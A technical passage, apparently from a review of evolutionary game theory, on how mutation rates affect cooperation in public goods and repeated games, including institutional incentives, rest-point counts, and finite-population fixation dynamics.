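The amount of cooperation is also not the only measure of an incentive. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, compare incentives by the average payoff they lead to, after charging every player an equal fee to fund the institution. The fee does not affect the payoff gap, but it does affect what people earn. Applying their measure to the worked game with δ = 0.2, and starting from full cooperation, gives:

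| μ | Cooperators, punishment | Average payoff, punishment | Cooperators, reward | Average payoff, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.75 | 48.3% | 0.96 |
| 0.08 | 73.4% | 1.11 | 49.0% | 0.97 |
| 0.09 | 41.8% | 0.44 | 49.1% | 0.98 |

Punishment is better than reward up to the fold and much worse beyond it. Fines become more common as cooperation falls, and each one reduces the average payoff, whereas rewards return most of the fee to the players. Even at μ = 0.09, punishment is slightly better than no institution, which would leave 18% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.35.

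Dong and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in groups of four with r = 2. They interpret mutation as error, where each individual has a small probability of adopting a random strategy. They also halve the effect of payoffs, so their error rates of 0.01 and 0.1 correspond to the same values of μ here. At 0.01, the highest average payoff comes from reward when the budget is small or large, and from punishment or a mixture of both incentives when it is intermediate. At 0.1, reward is best for every budget. This result also holds for the other group sizes and multiplication factors they tested, and when the institution sometimes punishes or rewards the wrong person.

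When errors are frequent enough to leave a single rest point, they find a critical budget below which reward produces more cooperation and above which punishment does. At an even mix of cooperators and defectors, both incentives raise the relative payoff of cooperators by the same amount, δ(2 − 2^(1−d)). When this amount equals a, both lead to half cooperators. The critical budget is therefore δ = a/(2 − 2^(1−d)), which is 0.267 in their example and 0.206 in the worked game. With a larger budget, cooperators are in the majority and punishment has the stronger effect.

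In the model of Dong and colleagues, the best policy for intermediate budgets without mutation is to spend as much as possible on rewards while keeping full cooperation stable. This policy performs poorly with even a little mutation because a lone defector earns exactly as much as the cooperators. Full cooperation is therefore not a regular equilibrium, and mutation can move it a long way or remove it. With a budget of 0.4, for example, μ = 0.01 produces 17% defectors.

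Switching from reward to punishment as cooperators become common, the approach named in the title *First carrot, then stick*, works better under mutation. If the institution switches when half the population cooperates, any budget above 0.206 in the worked game gives cooperators the higher payoff, whatever their share of the population. With a budget of δ = 0.21, there is only one rest point at each positive mutation rate, and at μ = 0.01 it has 98.4% cooperators. Without mutation, either incentive alone would need a budget of at least 0.4 to guarantee full cooperation. This assumes that the institution knows the current share of cooperators.

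In the exclusion model of Liu and colleagues, cooperation is highest when excluders act immediately, but the outcome again depends on a threshold in the mutation rate. By contrast, *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024) finds that staying out of the game supports cooperation only when people do so for individualistic or prosocial reasons, a result that is robust to mutation.

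### Counting rest points in random games

One way to find out how often games have several rest points is to draw the payoffs at random and count. Duong and Han did this in 2019 for games with two strategies and d players, with independent, normally distributed payoffs and a copying error probability q. Substituting t = x/(1 − x) turns the rest-point equation into a polynomial equation of degree d + 1, whose positive roots correspond to the interior rest points. Duong and Han found that mutation increases the average number of interior rest points, and that this average is largest when mutation is rare.

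A calculation near the corners explains the increase. Suppose that everyone uses one strategy and earns u, and that a newcomer with the other strategy would earn v. With rare copying errors, there is a rest point where the newcomers' share is approximately

qu/(u − v).

It lies inside the simplex if u and u − v have the same sign, which has probability 3/4 for these random payoffs. The two corners therefore add 3/2 to the average number of interior rest points as soon as q is positive. In two-player games, the average rises from 0.5 to 2 and then falls to about 1.7 at q = 1/2.

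Part of this increase comes from negative payoffs, which have no meaning as birth rates. Under additive mutation, a corner contributes an interior rest point only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Each corner is one with probability 1/2, so the average number of interior rest points rises by 1 instead of 3/2.

Duong and Han interpret the higher count as greater behavioural diversity. But most of the additional rest points are former corners that have moved slightly inward, and a population with 1% of a second strategy is hardly more diverse than one without it. If we count the corners too, mutation lowers the average total in two-player games from 2.5 to 2.

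The number of players, d, matters more. Without mutation, the average number of interior rest points grows roughly as the square root of d. Numerical results suggest the same growth with mutation, but Duong and Han leave the proof as an open problem. Public goods games with institutional incentives are unusually simple because they have at most four rest points for any group size.

*Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games* (Duong and Han, 2021) derives exact probabilities for the number of equilibria in two-player social dilemmas. The payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, so full defection is again a rest point at every q. The other two payoffs are uniformly distributed within the range that defines each game.

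Their formulas show that mutation often removes the cooperative state in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate. Without mutation, every such game has three rest points. At q = 0.1, 60.7% of the games still have three. In 33.7%, the cooperative state has merged with the unstable one and both have disappeared, leaving only full defection. In the other 5.6%, full defection has become unstable.

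In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a very small positive q reduces the usual number of rest points from two to one, because the rest point at full cooperation moves out of the simplex. At q = 0.1, about 17% of Prisoner's Dilemmas have a mixed rest point as well as full defection. The 2019 paper reports a similar jump for the Stag Hunt in the probability of exactly two rest points, but this probability is zero at q = 0 and tends to zero as q does, so there is no jump.

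Researchers may know payoffs only approximately, for instance from laboratory measurements of competing microbes. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics*, therefore let a payoff vary around a known value. If the uncertain payoff is what a defector earns from a cooperator, more mutation makes exactly two rest points more likely in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and less likely in the other two games. If it is what a cooperator earns from a defector, more mutation makes exactly two rest points more likely in all four games. The effect of mutation can therefore depend on which payoff is uncertain, even when the type of dilemma is known.

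With two strategies in one population, stable and unstable rest points alternate, so the number of rest points determines how many are stable. This no longer holds when several populations interact. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) studies random games without mutation. When two populations with two strategies each play both within and between populations, an interior rest point exists in 21.6% of games and is stable in a quarter of those.

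If individuals interact only with the other population, an interior rest point exists in 25% of games and is never asymptotically stable. In half of these games, closed orbits surround it, as in matching pennies, and weak additive mutation would make it asymptotically stable.

### A single rest point at high mutation rates

The eigenvalue bound of Bauer and colleagues, above which only one rest point remains, holds for the general term M(c_i − x_i). Their proof starts from very high mutation rates. With R(x) again the right-hand side of the replicator equation, a rest point satisfies

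x = c + R(x)/M.

When M is very large, the right side of the equation hardly changes with x, so the equation can have only one solution. The proof then follows this solution as M decreases. The number of rest points can change only if the Jacobian with mutation stops being invertible at one of them, which cannot happen while M exceeds the real part of every eigenvalue of the Jacobian without mutation.

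For punishment with δ = 0.2, R(x) = −0.2x + 0.4x² − 0.2x⁶, and its greatest slope is 0.187. Since M = 2μ, the theorem guarantees a single rest point when μ is above 0.093. The fold is at μ = 0.081, so the bound is only slightly higher than necessary here. The bound on M does not depend on the mutation targets, so it also holds if most mutants cooperate or most defect.

As M increases, the remaining rest point approaches the mutation targets. For uniform mutation among n strategies, replacing R(x) by its value at the uniform mix gives

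x_i ≈ 1/n + (f_i − f̄)/(n²μ),

with the payoffs calculated at the uniform mix. In the worked game with μ = 1, this gives 49.8% cooperators whether the institution spends its budget of 0.2 on fines or on rewards, and 45% if there is no institution.

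## Comparing the equation with finite populations

The replicator equation with mutation treats the population as infinite, so it leaves out the effects of chance. In a population of N individuals, a strategy can die out by chance and stay absent until a mutation brings it back. The effect of chance depends mainly on how many mutants appear per generation. If there are many, the population stays close to the equation's rest points. If there are few, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, and even the most common strategy can differ from the one the equation predicts.

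### Imitation with random exploration

In *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2012) derive the additive form from a simple process. At each step, one randomly chosen individual may change strategy. With probability u, it switches to one of the n − 1 other strategies at random. Otherwise, it picks a random role model and copies its strategy with a probability that depends on both their payoffs. One such rule uses the probability 1/2 + w(f_j − f_i), where f_i is the individual's payoff, f_j is the role model's, and w is the strength of selection, so individuals sometimes copy a worse strategy.

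At each step, someone switches from i to j with probability

(1 − u) x_i x_j [1/2 + w(f_j − f_i)] + u x_i/(n − 1).

To find the expected change in x_j, subtract the reverse flow and add up over i. The halves cancel, and the payoff terms combine into f_j − f̄. If N steps count as one generation, the result is

dx_j/dt = 2w(1 − u) x_j (f_j − f̄) + [u/(n − 1)] (1 − n x_j).

Dividing by 2w(1 − u) and rescaling time gives the additive form with μ = u/[2w(1 − u)(n − 1)]. If errors occur only when an individual copies a strategy, as in the version Bladon and colleagues study, the mutation term still depends on payoffs.

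The population also fluctuates randomly around this average motion. For small u, the change in x_j over one generation has a variance of about x_j(1 − x_j)/N, so the typical random change shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. As N grows with u and w fixed, the dynamics approach those of the deterministic equation.

### Why the number of mutants per generation matters

In the five-player public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, let w = 1/2, so that μ is almost equal to u. While cooperators are rare, each gains an imitator at rate 0.3 per generation and switches to defection at rate 0.7, because defectors earn 0.4 more. Mutation adds new cooperators at rate Nμ. If p_k is the long-run probability of having k cooperators, the flows between k and k + 1 balance when

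p_k (Nμ + 0.3k) = 0.7(k + 1) p_(k+1).

Solving this recursion gives p_0 = (4/7)^(Nμ/0.3) for the share of time without any cooperators. For N = 1,000:

| μ | Mutants per generation, Nμ | Average number of cooperators | Time without cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 24 | almost none |

The equation predicts the average correctly in every row, but in the first row this average combines long periods with no cooperators and short periods with a few. This doesn't make the equation less accurate here, because the payoff gap is constant. In other games, the outcome depends on whether a rare strategy is present.

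Traulsen and colleagues warn that even an equation with added noise fails when Nμ is far below 1. In the equation, a strategy's frequency can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, whereas in a real population the strategy can be absent for a long time. For larger mutation rates, they find excellent agreement between the equation and simulations of a rock-paper-scissors game in sufficiently large populations.

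Noise can also sustain oscillations that die out in the equation. Bladon and colleagues show this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where chance keeps pushing the population away from a stable rest point and it then spirals back. The same should happen in the optional public goods game, whose closed orbits become inward spirals under mutation. The noise has a variance of order 1/N and the damping is of order μ, so the typical size of the oscillations should be proportional to 1/√(Nμ).

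### Two orders of limits

"Large population, rare mutation" can mean two things. If N goes to infinity first and μ then goes to zero, a population that converges settles at a limit rest point. If mutation becomes rare first, with N fixed, the population is almost always uniform. Occasionally a mutant appears, and its strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone (fixation). The population therefore jumps between uniform states at rates that depend on the fixation probabilities.

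A mutant that earns the same as everyone else reaches fixation with probability 1/N, because each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the one whose strategy eventually takes over. For a strategy with a constant payoff advantage v, Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the probability

(1 − e^(−wv))/(1 − e^(−wvN)).

This formula assumes the Fermi rule, under which individual i copies individual j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w(f_j − f_i))). In the worked public goods game with N = 100, cooperators earn 0.424 less than defectors. The gap is slightly wider than the 0.4 in an infinite population because players cannot meet themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. With w = 1, a lone defector takes over a cooperating population with probability 0.35, while a lone cooperator takes over a defecting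 one with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Both orders of limits therefore lead to full defection.

They can disagree when there are two stable states. One example is the earlier game in which an institution spends 0.2 per player on fines, where the dividing line without mutation is at 51.9% cooperators. Under rare mutation, a finite population moves between full cooperation and full defection, and the ratio of the time it spends in each is

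ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(w Σ g_k).

Here ρ_C and ρ_D are the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector, and g_k is the payoff advantage of cooperators when there are k of them. The sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A group's budget is 1, so a defector with j cooperators among the other four players pays 1/(5 − j). Averaged over all population states, the five values of j are equally likely, and the fines add up to 0.4567N − 0.2. The payoff lost by cooperating adds up to 0.4N + 2, which leaves

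Σ g_k = 0.0567N − 2.2.

With w = 1 and N = 100, the ratio is about 32, so the population cooperates 97% of the time. With N = 20, it cooperates only 26% of the time. In large populations, rare mutation therefore favours cooperation, even though more than half of all starting points lead to defection. In two-player games, where payoffs are linear, the favoured state in a large population is always the one that more starting points lead to.

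This long-run result can take too long to observe. For N = 1,000, a single cooperator has a less than 10⁻²⁵ chance of taking over a population of defectors. The starting point then determines the observed outcome, as the equation predicts.

The two orders of taking limits can also disagree in simpler games. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* reviews a game with strategies A and B in which everyone playing A is the more efficient equilibrium. However low the noise level, only a small fraction of a large enough population plays A in the long run. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes how, at a fixed noise level, the population switches from mostly B to mostly A and then back to B as the number of players grows. If noise decreases while the number of players stays fixed and large, the population switches from B to A. *Sample Path Large Deviations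 for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) develops the mathematics for taking the population size to infinity first, as a step toward determining when the two orders agree.

*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) examines how rare mutation must be for the population to be almost always uniform, by comparing the true long-run distribution with the one calculated from jumps between uniform states. The required mutation rate depends on whether the strategies can coexist. According to Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, a mixture of two strategies that do well against each other lasts for a time that grows exponentially with N, so mutation must be exponentially rare in this case.

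The earlier game has g = f_C − f_D = 0.3 − x. Under the linear copying rule with w = 1/2, the number of cooperators rises by one (1 + g)/(1 − g) times as often as it falls by one. Summing the logarithm of this ratio over all states between x = 0 and x = 0.3 gives about 0.09N, so the time until cooperators die out grows roughly as e^(0.09N). That factor is about 9,000 for N = 100 and 10⁴⁰ for N = 1,000. In the larger population, no realistic mutation rate is low enough for cooperators to die out between mutations, so the equation's mixed rest point is the better description.

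### Chance on the line of cooperators and punishers

Cooperators and punishers earn the same when nobody defects, so selection does not counteract random drift along the line between them. In an infinite population, mutation moves the share of punishers, p, toward the limit of 0.371 at a rate of order μ. In a finite population of size N, p also drifts randomly, with a variance of order 1/N per generation. Mutation takes about 1/μ units of time to bring p close to the limit, while drift takes about N generations to move the population from one end of the line to the other. Mutation therefore keeps p near the limit only if Nμ is large.

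In the imitation process with linear copying, this can be made exact near the limit. Measured in generations, p moves along the line at the rate (u/2)h(p), where h(p) is the bracket in the earlier equation for dp/dt:

h(p) = 1 − 2p − 1.2p(1 − p)/(4p − 0.4).

The strength of selection cancels out because stronger selection makes each defector more damaging to punishers but makes defectors rarer by the same factor.

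The slope of h at 0.371 is −1.33, so a deviation shrinks at rate 0.67u. The variance that chance adds per generation is p(1 − p)/N = 0.233/N. Dividing this by twice the rate of shrinkage gives the long-run variance, and its square root is

0.42/√(Nu).

For Nu = 1, this standard deviation is larger than the distance from the limit to the end of the line where nobody punishes. For Nu = 100, it is 0.042, and the population stays close to the limit. The unstable rest point, at 0.159, is 0.21 below the stable one. The standard deviation equals this distance when Nu is about 4.

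Integrating twice the pull divided by the variance, which is Nu · h(p)/[p(1 − p)], from p = 0.159 to p = 0.371 gives about 0.1Nu. The cooperative state's expected lifetime before the population drifts past the unstable point therefore grows roughly as e^(Nu/10). This factor is 2.7 when Nu = 10 and about 20,000 when Nu = 100. If one update in a thousand is exploratory (u = 0.001), the cooperative state needs a population of around 100,000 to be secure.

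When mutation is very rare, the limit at 0.371 has no influence. A population that starts there drifts until it has lost either its cooperators or nearly all its punishers. Under neutral drift, the share of punishers reaches 10% before 100% with probability (1 − 0.371)/(1 − 0.1), or about 70%. Once it falls to 10%, the next defector can invade. In the simulations in *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation*, cooperators and punishers likewise coexist for a while and drift neutrally before defectors take over. If punishers act only when a threshold is met, a low threshold prolongs the coexistence, while a high one almost eliminates it.

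### Compulsory and voluntary games

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, simulated these effects in a population of 100, with the same group size, contributions and fines as in the earlier game with punishers. Some versions add loners with a fixed income of 1. An individual copies a random role model who earns more, however small the difference, and chooses at random whether to copy one who earns the same. The results are averages over a billion steps.

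Without punishers or loners, defectors were in the majority at every mutation rate. When punishment was possible but participation compulsory, defectors also took over at low mutation rates, but cooperators became the most common type at rates of about 0.2 and above. Cooperators do best at these higher rates because mutation keeps supplying punishers, who give up some of their own payoff to keep the number of defectors down.

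In voluntary games at low rates, punishers prevailed instead. The long-run shares follow from the fixation probabilities, which take simple values under this copying rule:

- A defector always takes over a population of cooperators.
- A loner always takes over a population of defectors, who earn nothing.
- A cooperator or punisher takes over a population of loners with probability 1/2. Alone, it has no partner and earns the same as a loner, but if a second one appears, both earn more.
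- Cooperators and punishers replace each other with probability 1/N.

No other takeover is possible. Let s be the share of time that the population consists only of cooperators. The flows balance when defectors and loners also have share s. Punishers gain s/2 from loners and s/N from cooperators, and they lose 1/N of their own share, so their share must be s(N + 2)/2. Since all the shares sum to one,

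s = 2/(N + 8).

For N = 100, the population therefore consists only of punishers 94% of the time and only of loners 2% of the time. Without loners, however, nothing could replace a population of defectors. If there are loners but no punishers, the population spends half its time as loners, a quarter as cooperators and a quarter as defectors.

These shares assume that the next mutant arrives only after the previous one has died out or taken over. A neutral mutant needs about N generations, or N² steps, to take over, so Traulsen and colleagues require N²u to be far below 1. For N = 100, u must be well below 0.0001. Their approximation for frequent mutation requires Nu to be far above 1, so for the same N, u must be well above 0.01. Mutation rates between these two ranges require simulation.

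Punishment fails at low mutation rates in the compulsory game partly because of chance and partly because of the copying rule. In the replicator equation, punishers survive because their disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rarer. Under the simulated rule, cooperators win every comparison with punishers if even one defector is present. The punishers' share p then declines at a rate close to (1 − u)p(1 − p), while mutation adds (u/2)(1 − 3p) if mutants choose equally between the other two strategies. For punishers to hold at the 10% needed to deter defectors, this loss and gain must balance at p = 0.1, which gives u ≈ 0.2. This matches the rate at which Traulsen and colleagues report a stable cooperative state alongside the defecting one. The limit of 0.371 therefore requires both a large population and copying that responds to the size of payoff differences.

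Such mutation rates are far too high for genes. Traulsen and colleagues argue that people experiment much more often than genes mutate, and cite an observation that about 20% of players contribute in compulsory games without punishment, although defecting always pays more. That supports a high rate only if random exploration explains these contributions, and some players may have had other reasons, such as a wish to be fair.

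### A population of ten with police

*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* compares the equation's rest points with the exact long-run distribution for the same game in a finite population. The population has only ten members, who all play together. With three types, there are 66 possible combinations, few enough to find the probability of each numerically.

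When mutation is rare, the equation has a single stable rest point, near full defection. At intermediate rates a second one appears near full cooperation, and at high rates only the cooperative one remains. Only the defecting state is stable at low rates, partly because the model includes mistakes. Cooperators and punishers occasionally defect by accident, and punishers pay to fine them, so punishing is costly even when no one's strategy is to defect. In the default settings, this cost is about 5% of a contribution, which weak mutation cannot offset.

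At low and intermediate mutation rates, full defection is at least ten times as probable as any other state in the exact distribution. At intermediate rates, this is true even when most starting points lead to the cooperative rest point under the equation. The uniform populations of cooperators and of punishers are also more probable than their neighbouring states, because a uniform population cannot change until a mutant appears. The punisher population is the more probable of the two, although cooperators outnumber punishers at the equation's cooperative rest point. At high mutation rates, the distribution peaks near this rest point, in agreement with the equation.

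With only ten individuals and the default mutation rate of 0.06, fewer than one mutant appears per ten updates on average, so the disagreement is expected from the scaling argument. The study also divides a larger population into 20 groups of ten and lets members occasionally copy people from other groups. With enough copying between groups, cooperators and punishers become common at the same mutation rate, because successful groups can spread their strategies to groups of defectors. Total population size therefore determines the outcome only if the population is well mixed.

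### Rankings under weak selection

If selection is very weak, chance keeps every strategy's average frequency close to 1/n, and the interesting question is which strategies end up slightly above it. Antal and colleagues solved this for two-player games with any number of strategies and any mutation rate. Let a_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, and let u now be the probability that an offspring draws a random strategy from the full list. Strategy k has an average frequency above 1/n when

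L_k + Nu H_k > 0.

L_k = (1/n) Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii) measures how well strategy k does in pairwise takeovers against the other strategies. H_k is the payoff of strategy k minus the average payoff when all strategies are equally common. L_k determines the outcome when Nu is small, and H_k determines it when Nu is large. Two strategies can be compared by their values of L_k + Nu H_k.

In one example from Antal and colleagues, cooperators earn 10 against cooperators and 1 against defectors, while defectors earn 11 and 2. Defectors earn 1 more against either opponent, and without a third strategy they are more common at every mutation rate. Antal and colleagues then add loners, who earn nothing and give nothing to anyone they meet. With loners, L is 8/3 for cooperators and 4/3 for defectors, and H is 1 for cooperators and 5/3 for defectors. Cooperators are therefore the most common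 type when Nu is below 2, and defectors are when it is above 2.

Loners help cooperators because cooperators replace loners more easily than defectors do. Two cooperators earn 10 each when they meet, while two defectors earn only 2, so a small group of cooperators spreads faster among loners. The effect is small. With a selection strength of 0.1/N, the formula for the average frequencies gives 37.3% cooperators, 35.5% defectors and 27.2% loners at Nu = 0.1, and 33.7% cooperators and 33.8% defectors at Nu = 10. The deterministic replicator equation instead predicts nearly all defectors when mutation is rare.

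In another example, changing the mutation rate alone can put the frequencies of three strategies in six different orders relative to one another and to 1/3. Simulations with only 30 individuals agree closely with the formula.

Such reversals cannot happen in two-player games with only two strategies. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) proves that, for a wide class of processes, the same condition determines which strategy is more common at any mutation rate and any strength of selection. Reversals can happen in games played in larger groups. In the fines example with N = 100 and w = 1, cooperators are in the majority 97% of the time when mutation is very rare. At high mutation rates the equation has a single rest point with more defectors than cooperators, so in a large population the ranking must reverse at some intermediate mutation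 rate.

### Does uniform mutation favour cooperation?

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, object that some results about cooperation depend on the assumption that every strategy can mutate into every other with equal probability. With two strategies and rare mutation, the ratio of the times a population spends in each uniform state equals the ratio of fixation probabilities multiplied by the ratio of mutation rates. In the fines example, cooperation would lose its advantage at N = 100 if mutation from cooperation to defection were 32 times as frequent as the reverse. Because fixation probabilities change exponentially with population size, only an implausibly large mutation bias would cancel the advantage in much larger populations.

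The first test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies. Each strategy specifies whether to cooperate or defect in the first round, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Under uniform mutation, tit-for-tat is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. If a mutation can change only one of these three choices, each strategy has three possible mutants instead of seven. Unconditional defection then overtakes tit-for-tat at a much lower strength of selection, and the population spends less time cooperating.

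The optional public goods game with punishment is their other test. They assume that loners mutate into participants less often than other mutations occur, perhaps because social life requires several new abilities or because people who avoid risk hesitate to join. If these mutations are rarer by a factor κ, the flow calculation for the voluntary game still applies, except that loners' share rises from s to s/κ. Participation is more common than abstention only if

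κ > 2/(N + 6).

For N = 100, this threshold is about 0.019. At κ = 0.01, the population consists of loners 65% of the time and of punishers 33% of the time. Under uniform mutation, these figures are 2% and 94%. García and Traulsen also examine a version with 24 strategies, in which players can punish any of the other types. Allowing only one trait to change at a time again favours players who abstain and punish nobody.

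One defence of uniform mutation is that the alternatives also involve choices. García and Traulsen report that exchanging the codes of two strategies in the repeated game makes a third strategy, which defects once and then always cooperates, the most common under strong selection. They argue that their own coding is justified because it follows from what the strategies do, but concede that many other mutation patterns would be arbitrary. Uniform mutation at least favours no single strategy when there is no selection. If the population is large and the equilibrium is regular, it also gives the same limit as any other choice of mutation targets.

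This reply does not apply to results that depend on rare jumps between uniform states or on a line of rest points, because the mutation pattern helps determine those results. For such results, a modeller should test several plausible patterns and report which conclusions hold across them.

### Mutation rates in direct reciprocity

Cooperation in repeated games may depend on population size and the mutation rate. Nowak's simulations of August 2026 vary the two separately, using strategies that respond to the last one or two rounds. In populations of 100 with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁴, payoffs stay low in many prisoner's dilemmas. In populations of 1,000 with a rate of 10⁻², which produces ten mutants per generation, strategies that remember two rounds reach the maximum payoff in nearly every game tested.

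Nowak examines the reasons in a game where the giver loses almost as much by helping as the receiver gains. With 1,000 individuals and strong selection, the population spends more time defecting than cooperating at mutation rates below 10⁻⁴. At rates between 0.005 and 0.05, it cooperates nearly all the time. Above 0.05, mutation overwhelms selection, and the population stays in a state with intermediate payoffs.

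Mutation shortens the periods of defection because it supplies the reciprocating strategies that can invade. Its effect on periods of cooperation depends on population size. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift toward being too lenient, which lets defectors back in. In populations of 500 or 1,000, mutation maintains a mixture of strategies that slows this drift, so cooperation lasts as long or longer at higher mutation rates, up to the point where mutation overwhelms selection. In populations of 100, more mutation makes cooperation end sooner.

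Nμ alone is therefore not enough to predict cooperation here. A population of 100 would need a mutation rate of 0.1 to have ten mutants per generation, and mutation that frequent disrupts the strategies it introduces. Only a large population can have both many mutants per generation and a low mutation rate per individual.

García and Traulsen's objection also applies to these simulations, because Nowak's mutation produces extreme strategies disproportionately often. When mutants are drawn evenly from the whole range of strategies, few games reach the maximum payoff.
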